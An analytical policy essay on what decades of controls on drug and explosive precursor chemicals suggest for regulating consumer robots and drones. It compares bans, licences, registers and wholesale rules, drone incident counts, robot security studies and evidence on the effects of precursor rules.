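# What Controls on Precursor Chemicals Teach About Governing Consumer Robots and Drones

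## Precursor chemicals, consumer robots and the controls on each

A precursor chemical has lawful uses but can also be turned into an illegal drug or an explosive. Governments have regulated such chemicals since the late 1980s, because drug makers and bomb builders often get their ingredients from the same shops and suppliers as everybody else. Consumer robots and drones pose a similar problem. Shops sell them to anyone, and most owners use them for harmless tasks such as filming a wedding or cleaning a floor, but a small number of people will want them for spying, smuggling or attacks. Products with both lawful and harmful uses are usually called dual-use. Regulators have far more experience with dual-use chemicals than with dual-use machines, and some of their controls on chemicals have worked less well than hoped.

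### Two chemicals, and the trouble with a ban

The standard drug example is pseudoephedrine (PSE), the decongestant in many cold and sinus medicines and the main ingredient in much illegally made methamphetamine, a powerful and addictive stimulant. However, the motorcycle gangs behind the first illegal laboratories in the 1960s used other chemicals, according to *Methamphetamine* (Franco, 2007), a background paper for the US Congress. The saying "No PSE, no Meth", which North Carolina's health department repeats in its *Pseudoephedrine Requirements*, therefore overstates how much the drug depends on PSE.

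Hydrogen peroxide, which households use as a disinfectant and hair bleach, and ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, are both explosive precursors. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), written by a committee that advised the US government, ranks 28 precursors in three groups. Both chemicals are among the ten in the top group, chosen partly for their record of use in past attacks. The committee warned that a chemical in a lower group could move up at any time. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) names Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester in 2017 and Lyon in 2019 among the places where terrorists used home-made explosives.

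The most direct way to control a precursor is to ban its sale, as Mexico did in 2008 with pseudoephedrine and its close relative ephedrine (Freeman, Talbert and Troske, 2016, *Impact of State Laws Regulating Pseudoephedrine on Methamphetamine Production and Abuse*). But nearly all buyers of precursors are honest, and bans deprive people with colds of a medicine and farmers of a fertiliser. Bans may also prevent less harm than expected. The National Academies committee pointed out that most explosives incidents in the United States involved commercial explosives, gunpowder or the filling of fireworks, perhaps because people can get these legally and easily. Even perfect control of precursors would not prevent those incidents.

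The harm a ban does depends on how much legitimate use it prevents, and EU legislators have tried to judge this one chemical at a time. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), they concluded that the public had no legitimate use for four chemicals above a set concentration, so they ended licences for them. For a few others, they accepted that some private users need a stronger product, and let member states license those users up to a second, higher limit. They weighed the level of threat, the volume of trade, and whether a product could be made weak enough to be much less useful for bombs but still do its ordinary job. Regulators can limit a chemical's concentration, but it is not obvious what the equivalent limit on a robot would be.

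### Five types of control

Several kinds of control fall between a ban and unrestricted sale. The National Academies committee described four options for retail sales, the strictest of which is a ban. The committee had in mind bans on particular quantities, concentrations or formulations, so a shop might still sell small packs after large ones were banned.

Under a *licence* system, a buyer needs permission from the authorities before buying. Getting permission could involve a background check and proof of need, and an online seller could ask for the licence number before checkout. The system is attractive because it vets buyers before they have the product, but every honest buyer has to go through the vetting too.

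A *register* is less restrictive. Anyone may buy, but the buyer shows an official photo ID and signs, and the authorities can consult the record later. It does not stop someone with bad intentions and a valid ID from buying the goods, but it gives the police a way to find out who bought them.

The committee called its mildest option "business as usual plus". It keeps existing rules and puts no new restrictions on buyers. Governments and trade groups add training for shop staff, outreach to sellers, and *suspicious-transaction reports*, which sellers send to the authorities when a purchase or attempted purchase looks wrong.

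The four options overlap. The committee said that any of them could come with voluntary or compulsory training and reporting, and that a ban, a licence or a register could also give sellers the right to refuse suspicious customers. To spare businesses, it considered placing new controls only on private buyers, but conceded that telling them from commercial buyers could be difficult, as the EU had found. The committee did not recommend one option over the others. It was unsure whether each would do more good than harm, and it asked for a much more detailed analysis before anyone regulated.

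All four options apply to retail sales. The fifth type, *wholesale control*, regulates makers, importers and bulk distributors. In Canada, for example, companies that made, imported, exported or distributed pseudoephedrine needed a licence from January 2003, and from July they also had to obtain signed end-use declarations from unlicensed customers. Freeman and colleagues note that the Canadian rules followed the pattern of the American ones, which had also started with distributors. For explosives precursors, too, the National Academies committee found that US federal controls concentrated on import, manufacture, storage and bulk transport. It found very little oversight of retail sales, especially online, where the seller never meets the buyer and may not know what the chemical is for.

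The term *point-of-sale control* covers more than one of these types. It means any rule that applies when the buyer pays, such as a quantity limit, an identity check or a requirement to keep goods behind the counter. Regulators usually combine several such rules and often add a wholesale control.

### How the chemical regimes grew

The main steps, in order:

- **1988.** Governments meeting in Vienna adopted the United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances. Article 12 commits them to monitor international trade in listed precursors and to seize shipments when there is good evidence that drug makers are the real customers. For the most sensitive chemicals, an importing country can ask for warning before a shipment leaves.
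- **1989.** The first big US precursor law, the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988, took effect. Dealers in bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine had to keep records, report, and give notice of imports and exports. Finished tablets and capsules stayed outside the law.
- **1994.** A second US law, which Congress had passed in 1993, brought in tablets containing ephedrine alone. It also made importers, exporters and distributors register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which could now strike a company off without proving criminal intent.
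- **1996.** Congress extended the controls to ordinary cold and sinus medicines, though loosely. The Federal Register's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006) gives a threshold of 24 grams for medicines that combined ephedrine with another drug, and a general exemption for blister packs on shop shelves.
- **2000.** Congress cut the pseudoephedrine threshold to 9 grams per transaction, in packs of no more than 3 grams, and kept the blister-pack exemption.
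- **2006.** The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act put these medicines behind the counter, with daily and monthly limits, identity checks and a logbook.
- **2019.** The EU adopted Regulation 2019/1148 in place of a 2013 regulation under which national rules had drifted apart. The new text narrowed what a member state may license and gave online marketplaces the same duty as sellers to detect and report suspicious transactions.

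According to Franco, the 1988 act was the first major US federal attempt to control the ingredients of methamphetamine. It dealt with bulk powder, and Congress took another eighteen years to regulate sales at the pharmacy counter. The European rules on explosives precursors, by contrast, started with private buyers. They still let member states choose different controls. In the European Commission's overview, sixteen of the 27 member states have a ban in place and eight have a licensing regime, in some cases for a single substance.

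Under the 2006 law, a customer buying pseudoephedrine at an American pharmacy must ask at the counter, show photo identification, and sign a logbook. The logbook records the product, the quantity, the date and time, and the customer's name and address, and the pharmacy must keep each record for at least two years. The pharmacy may not sell one customer more than 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine in a day. Customers also break the law if they knowingly buy more than 9 grams at retail in 30 days, according to the DEA's *CMEA General Information*.

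The limits roughly match what one heavy user would need. Freeman and colleagues give the maximum daily dose as 240 milligrams, so an adult who took the full dose every day for 30 days would need 7.2 grams. The daily limit covers 15 days at that rate, and the monthly limit leaves 1.8 grams to spare. Someone buying for two heavy users in the same household could reach the monthly limit. In the National Academies' terms, the law is a hybrid that combines a register with a ban on large quantities. Most real controls are mixtures of this kind, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which part was responsible for any effect.

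### What the public can buy in late 2026

Consumer robots are robots sold to the general public. They include household machines such as robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, four-legged "robot dogs", and humanoids, which have a torso, two arms, a head and often two legs so that they can work in places built for people. Drones are small aircraft with no pilot on board that the owner steers by remote control or that follow a route on their own. Some of these machines use a lot of *embodied AI*, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, and others use almost none.

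Most consumer robots sold are floor cleaners. *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that companies sold close to 20 million consumer service robots in 2024, 11% more than the year before, and that machines for household chores made up by far the largest share.

Humanoids are a tiny but fast-growing share of that total. The research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments in 2025 at around 15,000, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a slightly higher figure, for installations. Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ a little more. Counterpoint counted over 22,000 shipments in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). IDC put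 China's shipments alone at more than 19,000, or 77.9% of the world total, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), which implies a total above 24,000. By the end of September, Counterpoint's count for the year had passed 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). That is well over twice the 2025 figure with three months still to go, so the differences between the firms' estimates are small compared with the growth.

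Few humanoid robots go to private homes. In Counterpoint Research's breakdown for the first half of 2026, more than 60% went into entertainment and performance or into research and producing training data. Service and guidance work took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehousing 5%. That leaves perhaps 3% for everything else, although some private purchases may be counted under entertainment or research.

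The home market is starting to open, however, and prices are falling. In June 2026 the Chinese company Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 humanoid from 39,900 yuan (about $5,800) to 29,900 yuan (about $4,350) and began offering it for immediate delivery. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) adds that the R1 supports development and customisation, so buyers can change what it does. A few days later another Chinese maker, UBTECH, unveiled its first full-sized consumer humanoid, the U1. The company said it already had 11,000 orders, according to TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026). These are orders rather than deliveries, but they equal nearly three-quarters of the humanoids the industry shipped in 2025. In the United States, 1X's home robot NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month on subscription, according to Hale's *Humanoid Robot Price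 2026* (2026). Hale also warns that a person may have to steer the robot remotely through some of its work. American buyers have fewer choices than others because the government moved in July 2026 to ban new imports of foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs.

Robot dogs and drones cost less than humanoids. Unitree launched its Go2 robot dog at about $1,600 in 2023, and the Chinese drone maker DJI launched the Neo, a small camera drone, at $199 in 2024. Drones are also far more common than humanoids. In 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air regulator, had roughly 800,000 drones on its register, about half of them for recreation. The true number is higher, because hobbyists register once for all their drones and don't have to register if they fly only drones under 250 grams. The US register alone listed about fifty times as many machines as humanoid makers shipped worldwide that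 year.

Any new rule on drone sales will therefore come after hundreds of thousands of drones have reached private owners, much as the 2006 law came after decades of open sale of cold medicine. Nearly all the humanoids that the public will ever own, however, are still unsold. For both products, the regulator has to decide which of the five types of control would reduce misuse while placing a tolerable burden on honest buyers and sellers: a ban, a licence, a register, existing rules with training and outreach, or a wholesale control.

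## The harms to be reduced, and how a robot differs from a chemical

A regulator has to name the harm before choosing among bans, licences, registers and other controls, because a control can reduce only the harm it acts on. Legislators wrote precursor laws with one harm in mind, that someone would buy a lawful product to make a drug or a bomb. Robots and drones can do harm in at least four ways, and in three of them the buyer may be innocent.

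### Four harms

The owner of a robot or drone may misuse it on purpose, for example by flying drugs over a prison wall. An outsider may take control of it. It may hurt someone by accident, because of a fault or the owner's carelessness. Its cameras and microphones may also record more about the people nearby than the owner knows, and the data may go to the maker or an intruder. Spying by the owner, such as filming the neighbours with a drone, counts as deliberate misuse.

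Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, sort the risks of such machines into physical, informational, economic and social ones. Rules about who may buy a robot would do little about the economic and social risks, such as lost jobs and unclear liability, though these may turn out to be large. The physical risks are purposeful and accidental harm, and the main informational risk for a household is loss of privacy. Perlo and colleagues treat purposeful harm as one category, but a regulator of sales has to separate harm by the buyer from harm by someone else, because a shop can check only the buyer.

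Licences, quantity limits, registers and suspicious-transaction reports all depend on that check, so they are designed for dangers that lie in what the buyer will do. The owner of a robot that a stranger takes over, or that knocks over a toddler, would probably have passed every check. With spying, the shop may be checking the wrong party, since the risk comes from the manufacturer rather than the customer. A register could still help a little by letting a regulator warn owners about a dangerous flaw. Otherwise, these three harms are a matter for product law and certification.

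### Drones at airports, prisons and public events

Governments keep several counts of drone incidents, and each measures something different. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports every month from pilots, citizens and police, according to its *Drone Sightings Near Airports*. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) lists 617, 532 and 304 reports for the last three quarters of 2025, then 320 and 601 for the first two quarters of 2026. Reports nearly doubled between those last two quarters mostly because people fly drones more in summer. Compared with the same quarter of 2025, reports in the second quarter of 2026 fell by about 3%.

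The FAA's drone sightings are also only reports, and some can't be confirmed. In June 2026 the crew of a United Airlines flight reported a possible drone on the approach to Newark, and the FAA, working with the FBI and local police, found no evidence of one. Three days later a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near John F. Kennedy airport, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft. The FAA's entries include details such as the aircraft's altitude and whether the pilot took evasive action, but a pilot who glimpses a drone for a second can't tell what its owner intended.

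Prison figures come closer to measuring deliberate misuse. HMPPS, the prison service for England and Wales, recorded 1,497 drone incidents in the year to March 2026, down 13% from 1,712 the year before. Smugglers use drones to bring in drugs, weapons and phones, according to the Ministry of Justice's *New measures to tackle prison drones, drugs and boost employment* (2026). HMPPS counts an incident only if staff saw the drone, and it counts several drones seen together as one, so the figure probably understates the number of drone flights. But it also includes sightings of drones that delivered nothing. When an MP asked how often drones had brought in weapons or drugs, the minister Jake Richards gave only the overall total. In the same answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Prisons* (2025), he warned against treating a rise in reported incidents as a rise in incursions. The same caution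 should apply to a fall, especially as drug finds in prisons rose by 1% over the year.

The biggest recent test at public events was the football World Cup in the summer of 2026. Federal officers seized more than 700 drones in restricted airspace across the 11 American host cities (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts*, 2026). The FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the no-drone zones (Putman, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, 2026), so officers seized a little under half of those detected. Even if all 1,600 were different, registered drones, they would make up only one in 500 drones on the US register.

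Alexei Hoffman's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes hobbyists who want photographs as the most likely threat at the tournament. By early July the FBI had seized more than 500 drones, and very few of their operators qualified as malicious. Hoffman also notes that National Football League stadiums logged about a dozen drone incursions in the 2017 season and 2,845 in 2023. Better detection probably explains some of that rise, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

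Deliberate attacks are much rarer, but security planners worry about them far more. In June 2026 federal prosecutors charged five men over an alleged plot to kill officials and others at a martial-arts event at the White House, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot*. The department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri* alleges that one of the two conspired to procure and fly drones loaded with explosives, and that the other agreed to produce drone parts. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, pointed out that the court documents describe no confirmed explosive drone. If the allegations are true, a register of finished drones would have done little to stop a group that planned to make its own parts. Precursor laws already cover the explosives in such a plan.

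None of these counts separates malicious operators from careless ones, and no official series counts the people behind the incidents. One smuggler with one drone could account for dozens of prison sightings. Still, the World Cup seizures suggest that the largest group of offenders would pass any background check. Prison smuggling is the closest parallel to buying cold medicine for a methamphetamine laboratory, because the operator has a criminal purpose and usually a paying customer.

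### Security flaws, data collection and injuries

The evidence on takeover and spying comes mostly from researchers who bought or borrowed a robot and examined it. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), researchers took apart Unitree's G1 humanoid, inspected its software and monitored its network traffic. They found some sophisticated protections but also critical flaws, and concluded that an attacker could use the robot to leak data and as a base for breaking into other systems.

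Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the same model sent sensor and status data to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. They consider this a breach of European data protection law. This differs from hacking because the robot sent the data in normal operation. They also called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that other commercial robots may be less secure.

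Security varies a great deal between robot makers. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) compares six remotely operated four-legged models and treats Spot, from the American company Boston Dynamics, as something of a benchmark. It attributes the differences to cost targets, how makers deliver updates, and whether they design for company fleets or consumers. Robots made for professional use can also be insecure. In October 2025, the Spanish agency INCIBE-CERT disclosed several significant vulnerabilities in a robot covered by the survey that military forces use for perimeter security and reconnaissance.

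According to the survey, Unitree's humanoid and its robot dogs, including the Go2, share much of their software and the same cloud service, so a flaw in one is likely to affect the others. The nearest chemical equivalent to a takeover is theft, but a thief has to visit each warehouse in turn, while a single software flaw may expose every machine of one or more models at once. In the survey's timeline, events since 2023 move from academic research to the exploitation of robots already in use. The timeline lists only known events, so it doesn't show how likely any one owner is to suffer an attack.

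Perlo and colleagues add that robots that run on language models inherit those models' weaknesses, so safety rules that fail in a chatbot may also fail in a machine that can move. They also stress that mobility increases the risk to privacy. A security camera covers one room, whereas a household robot carries several kinds of sensor from room to room and can record visitors without their consent.

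Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial accidents rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. It is difficult to apply this to homes, which have no trained staff or fenced-off work areas but usually have lighter machines than factories do. They expect injuries to come from hardware faults, badly specified goals, and differences between the simulations in which developers train a robot and the real rooms where it works. These causes would apply in both homes and factories. A robot might, for example, put a full glass on a sloping table because it fails to predict what will happen next.

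### The two products, property by property

Precursor controls address only one harm, deliberate misuse. Even for that harm, a machine differs from a chemical in ways that make some controls work better and others worse.

| Property | Precursor chemical | Consumer robot or drone | Controls this helps | Controls this hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used up or durable | A drug maker uses up each batch and has to buy again | One machine serves its owner for years | Registers; licences to operate | Daily and monthly limits; reports that depend on repeat buying |
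| Harmful in quantity or as a single unit | Dangerous mainly in amounts beyond household need | One unit is enough to smuggle or spy | Licences that vet the buyer before the first purchase | Quantity limits |
| Needs conversion or works as sold | Someone has to process it, which takes skill and other ingredients | Films and carries small loads as sold; a bombing needs explosives too | Built-in limits | Registers that police consult after the sale, since they have less time to act |
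| Fixed or changed by software | Stays the same substance | Updates, or the owner's own programming, can change what it does | Built-in limits that the maker can add or repair later | One-time approvals and lists of permitted models |
| Anonymous or able to identify itself | Nothing in a loose powder points to the buyer | Many drones broadcast their identity in flight | Registers | Hardly any, though honest owners lose some privacy |
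| Replaceable by another product | Sometimes: other chemicals can yield the same drug | Often: another model, a second-hand machine or a home-built one | Rules that cover a whole class of machine | Rules that name particular products |

The second row shows the biggest problem with applying the chemical model to drones. The American limits on pseudoephedrine work, to the extent that they do, because a person with a cold needs little and a drug maker needs a lot, so a limit can be set between the two amounts. A hobbyist and a prison smuggler each need one drone, so no purchase limit can separate them. A limit might catch somebody who tried to buy fifty, but it would also catch farmers and companies that stage light shows, and it would have stopped hardly any of the World Cup incursions.

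Because a precursor has to be converted into a drug, the authorities also have time to intervene. A person who buys cold medicine to make methamphetamine still has to find other ingredients and a place to work, and may attract attention at each step. Someone who buys a drone to film a prison yard can do it the same afternoon. Controls on that kind of misuse therefore have to work before the sale or inside the machine.

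A robot's software can change after the sale, which can make the robot more dangerous or safer. The EU can set a concentration limit for a chemical because the bottle on the shelf has the strength that legislators assessed. A robot may gain abilities months after it is sold, and some, like Unitree's R1, come with support for owners who want to program them. Perlo and colleagues argue that highly autonomous machines that keep learning after they leave the factory strain existing methods of safety testing, because the machine in the home is no longer quite the same as the one tested. However, a maker can also fix a flaw in a million robots overnight with a software update, whereas it cannot change fertiliser it has already sold.

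A machine's clearest advantage over a chemical is that it can identify itself. Drones do this through Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts their identity and position during flight. *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, an FAA-sponsored university study by ASSURE, used Remote ID sensors near American airports to measure low-altitude drone traffic. These data are much better than a pilot's brief sighting at 3,000 feet, but they cover only the drones that broadcast, and the people most likely to comply are those who least need monitoring.

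### The chemical analogy in proposals to control AI chips

Some AI researchers have already borrowed from chemical control. They want governments to be able to limit the training of the most powerful AI models through the specialised chips that training requires. Their main chemical precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member countries. Members declare relevant facilities and materials every year, and a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, inspects them.

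In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) compare AI chips to the ingredients of chemical weapons. Chemical weapons have no lawful use, but many of their ingredients do, and a state can easily hide production. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore monitor the ingredients as well as the weapons. Similarly, they argue, controlling access to chips may be more practical than policing what finished AI models do. They also suggest production quotas for chips, like those the DEA sets each year for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate demand.

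*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why chips suit this approach. Training a large model is detectable, because it requires physical infrastructure that uses a lot of electricity. Governments can exclude buyers through export controls and licences. And the number of calculations is a measurable but rough proxy for what a model can do. The paper adds that the approach depends on the small number of companies, led by Taiwan's TSMC, that can make the most advanced chips.

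Consumer robots meet these conditions poorly. A drone in a cupboard uses no noticeable electricity. Most humanoids come from China, so a government might well keep some buyers from getting them, but people can build drones at home, unlike advanced chips. No single measure is a good guide to how dangerous a robot is. Weight comes closest, and the United States uses it to exempt the lightest hobby drones from registration. Weight indicates how badly a falling drone might hurt someone, but a light drone can carry a camera as well as a heavy one.

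The treaty's record is also a weak argument for retail controls. Its main success, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues, is the verified destruction of virtually all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, but the states that declared them had agreed to inspection, and shoppers have not. Even among states, one of the treaty's strongest powers is the right to demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator, and none has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The DEA's quotas bind manufacturers. Both precedents therefore support controls on makers and bulk suppliers, if they support anything outside their own field.

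One of the chip proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), explicitly exempts small owners. It would require official monitoring only for groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone could therefore keep chips worth as much as 25 of 1X's NEO home robots, or more than a hundred of Unitree's R1s, without official monitoring. The threshold makes sense because chips, like pseudoephedrine, are dangerous in bulk, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. The same logic applied to robots would lead to rules for large fleets under one operator but not for the owner of a single machine. That might be sensible for some attacks, but it would miss a smuggler with one drone.

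## Where in the supply chain to act

A control can apply at several points between the factory and the customer. A rule for makers, importers and distributors applies to a small number of companies that handle large volumes, while a rule for shops affects every customer and cashier. The best evidence on which works better comes from illegal drugs, because governments have tried both kinds of rule on the chemicals used to make them, and researchers have decades of data on arrests, hospital admissions and drug prices.

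### How researchers measure the effect of a rule

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) systematically reviewed this research in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* Of 11,289 search results, 26 studies met their standards. Together, these studies evaluated 37 interventions, nearly all of them laws or regulations. Twenty-three studies covered methamphetamine, three covered cocaine and one covered heroin (one study covered two drugs).

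All but two of the studies used an *interrupted time series*, which compares the trend of an outcome before and after a rule starts. Suppose a state counts its methamphetamine-related hospital admissions every month. A researcher uses the months before the rule to estimate what would have happened without it, then checks whether admissions departed from that path when the rule began. In simplified form:

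y(t) = N(t) + ω × I(t)

Here y(t) is the number of admissions in month t, and N(t) is the ordinary behaviour of the series, including its trend and seasonal variation. I(t) is 0 before the rule and 1 afterwards, so ω is the change the researcher attributes to the rule.

The method assumes that N(t) would have kept the same pattern without the rule. If a police crackdown began in the same month, ω would include its effect too. Good studies therefore add a control series that the rule should not affect, such as admissions for another drug. If both series fall together, something other than the rule is probably responsible.

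Giommoni and colleagues accepted an interrupted time series only if the rule had a clear starting date and the data included at least three points both before and after it. That is a low standard, since three monthly figures can't reveal a seasonal pattern, but many of the studies far exceeded it. A team led by James Cunningham produced twelve of the 26 studies, and some of its monthly series run from 1983 to 2000.

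### Wholesale rules did better than retail rules

The reviewers judged 14 of the 37 interventions effective, or 38%. The rate varied a great deal with the point in the supply chain.

| Where the intervention acted | Interventions | Judged effective | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Retail | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| Closure of a company that diverted chemicals | 2 | 2 | 100% |

These rates are rough. The reviewers count ten wholesale rules but describe about twelve, and counting twelve would lower the wholesale rate to 42%. Some laws also acted at both levels. For example, the US law that took effect in 1995 tightened reporting by distributors and set limits for shops. Two closures are too few for a success rate to mean much, especially since researchers are more likely to study the closure of a big supplier than of a small one.

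A rule could also be rated "effective" if it reduced only the number of illegal laboratories the police seized. Four of the seven retail successes are American state laws of this kind. Laboratory seizures dropped after each law, but the price of the drug hadn't changed in the cases where researchers checked it. Fewer laboratories still means fewer fires and poisonings, but not necessarily less methamphetamine use. If those four laws counted as failures, the retail success rate would drop to 3 of 25, or 12%.

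The reviewers were stricter with two wholesale rules on chemicals for making cocaine. Cocaine seizures fell by 29% after a 1992 rule, and the price of cocaine rose by 25% after a 1995 rule. In each case the other two measures didn't change, and the reviewers counted both rules as failures. A more even-handed test would count them as successes, which would raise the success rate for wholesale rules from 50% to 70% and widen the gap between wholesale and retail.

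Giommoni and colleagues attribute the gap to where drug producers get their ingredients. Large producers don't get theirs from pharmacies, so limits on pharmacy sales disrupt only small ones. The successful interventions cut off an ingredient that large producers depended on, either through strict rules for suppliers or by shutting down a company that was passing chemicals to criminals.

Acting at the wholesale level doesn't always work, however. In 2005 the US government regulated mixtures containing acetic anhydride, a chemical used to make heroin, but the heroin market didn't change. Heroin producers had mostly used the pure chemical, which the government already controlled. The reviewers say the rule may still have kept producers from falling back on the mixtures. In Canada, none of three wholesale rules from 2003 and 2004 worked. Methamphetamine-related hospital admissions rose by about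 20% after each of the last two, perhaps because larger and more capable groups took over from small producers.

The evidence as a whole has other weaknesses:

- Twenty of the 26 studies come from the United States, and none deals with fentanyl or other synthetic opioids, which now kill far more Americans than methamphetamine did when most of these laws passed.
- In seven studies, the reviewers saw a high risk that some unrelated event had influenced the results.
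- None of the studies examined in any depth how strictly the authorities enforced the rules, so a failed rule may be a badly designed one or one that nobody applied.
- The most recent intervention dates from 2010.

### Four cases with large effects

A few interventions had effects much larger than drug policy usually achieves.

| Intervention | Main changes afterwards | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|
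| US Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, in force from 1989 | Heroin price up 93% and purity down 40%; cocaine price up 36%; methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California down 35% | Two to five years for heroin, one to two for cocaine, up to three for methamphetamine |
| Closure of a US chemical supplier, 1995 | In California, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions down 50%, arrests down 50%, treatment admissions down 35% | Four months for the price, about 18 months for most other measures |
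| US rule on sodium permanganate, 2006 | Cocaine price up 100% and purity down 35%; Americans reporting use in the past year down 32% | Little or no recovery after five to eight years |
| Closure of a Mexican drug company, 2007 | Methamphetamine treatment admissions down 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas; Americans reporting use in the past month down 45% | Until 2008 for treatment; past 2014, with a partial recovery, for use |

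The 1989 act, the first big US precursor law, also covered chemicals for making heroin and cocaine, and it let officials suspend a shipment or bar a customer. Two research teams found that methamphetamine arrests in California fell after the act took effect. One estimated a 44% drop, and the other estimated a drop of 21% at first and 48% in the following year.

The evidence on the 1995 closure comes from a study by two economists, Dobkin and Nicosia. The reviewers give the year as 2005 in one place, but this is clearly a slip, since their results all refer to 1995. A more serious problem is that the second US precursor law took effect in August 1995. In California, Cunningham's team credited that law with a 48% fall in hospital admissions, a 51% fall in arrests and a 39% fall in treatment admissions. These figures are so close to Dobkin and Nicosia's that the two teams may have measured the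 same decline and attributed it to different causes, in which case the reviewers counted one success twice.

Some other figures for 1995 also conflict. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024), an earlier review of Cunningham's twelve studies, reports the fall in methamphetamine's purity after the 1995 law as 18% in the text and about 68 percentage points in a table. Almost all the other evidence indicates that the market suffered a severe shock that year, but its exact size is uncertain.

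The shock was also short. Even if hospital admissions had stayed at half their normal level for the full 18 months, California would have avoided about nine months' worth of them, and they were rising again for part of that time. This is still a large benefit from closing one company, but its short duration suggests that wholesale controls need constant follow-up, because producers look for new suppliers.

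The 2006 rule is an example of such follow-up. The 1989 act covered potassium permanganate, which cocaine producers use, but not its close substitute, sodium permanganate. American production and exports of sodium permanganate surged in the early 2000s. The 2006 rule made its distributors register with the Drug Enforcement Administration and keep records, and let the agency withdraw a distributor's licence.

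Unimed Pharm Chem de México, the Mexican company closed in 2007, had allegedly imported pseudoephedrine without authorisation, and police seized more than $200 million in cash. Mexico had already cut its pseudoephedrine imports in 2005. After it banned the chemical outright in 2008, treatment admissions in Mexico fell by a further 15%, but studies found no effect in the United States. The closure may have left little diverted supply for the ban to remove. This is hard to confirm because Mexico took five separate steps in under three years, and an interrupted time series can't easily separate the effects of events that close together.

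### Doubts about the largest effects

Some drug policy researchers find these results hard to believe, especially for cocaine. Jonathan Caulkins wrote in 2015 that Cunningham's cocaine paper was either the most important drug policy paper of the century or wrong. Giommoni doesn't go that far, but raises several objections to the team's work.

One problem is that cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to American streets, yet the team found that prices and purity changed as soon as the rules took effect. The team argues that producers keep no stockpiles of the chemicals, so a shortage would affect them at once. That might explain a sudden drop in production in Colombia, but the cocaine already on its way to New York should have kept prices stable for months.

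The cocaine shortage that followed the 2006 rule also has a rival explanation. In July of that year Colombia appointed a new defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, who shifted the country's anti-drug effort from destroying coca crops to targeting cocaine laboratories and shipments. Between 2006 and 2009, seizures rose by 60% and laboratory closures by 26%. Giommoni thinks Cunningham's team dismissed such explanations too quickly. Giommoni and colleagues call for studies of cocaine prices in other countries, which would be a good test. Those countries also get their cocaine from South America, so their prices should have jumped too if the American rule caused the shortage.

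The doubts extend to the studies of Mexico and heroin. In two papers the team dated Mexico's first restrictions to November 2005, when the country began to cut imports. In another it dated them to January 2005, when the government had only decided to tighten its controls, and found a 62% fall in the share of the more potent form of methamphetamine among American seizures. Giommoni found no evidence of deliberate manipulation, but asked the team to explain the choice. The heroin study had no control series, so it cannot rule out another cause for the 93% rise in price after 1989.

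Giommoni considers the results on American methamphetamine laws in the 1990s convincing, partly because Dobkin and Nicosia's work supports them. They are also the easiest to believe because methamphetamine reaches users much faster than cocaine, which makes an immediate effect plausible, and because several of the studies used other drugs for comparison. On this evidence, a wholesale rule can cut the supply of a drug sharply for a year or two. Claims that effects last seven or eight years rest mainly on the 2006 and 2007 cases, where too much else was happening to isolate the effect of the rules.

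### Explosives and the limits of counting attacks

Nobody could run this kind of study on explosives precursors, because attacks are too rare. The European Commission lists four successful attacks with home-made explosives between November 2015 and May 2017, which killed at least 195 people and injured over 1,000. A monthly count of such attacks would be almost all zeros, so one attack more or fewer could reverse the result.

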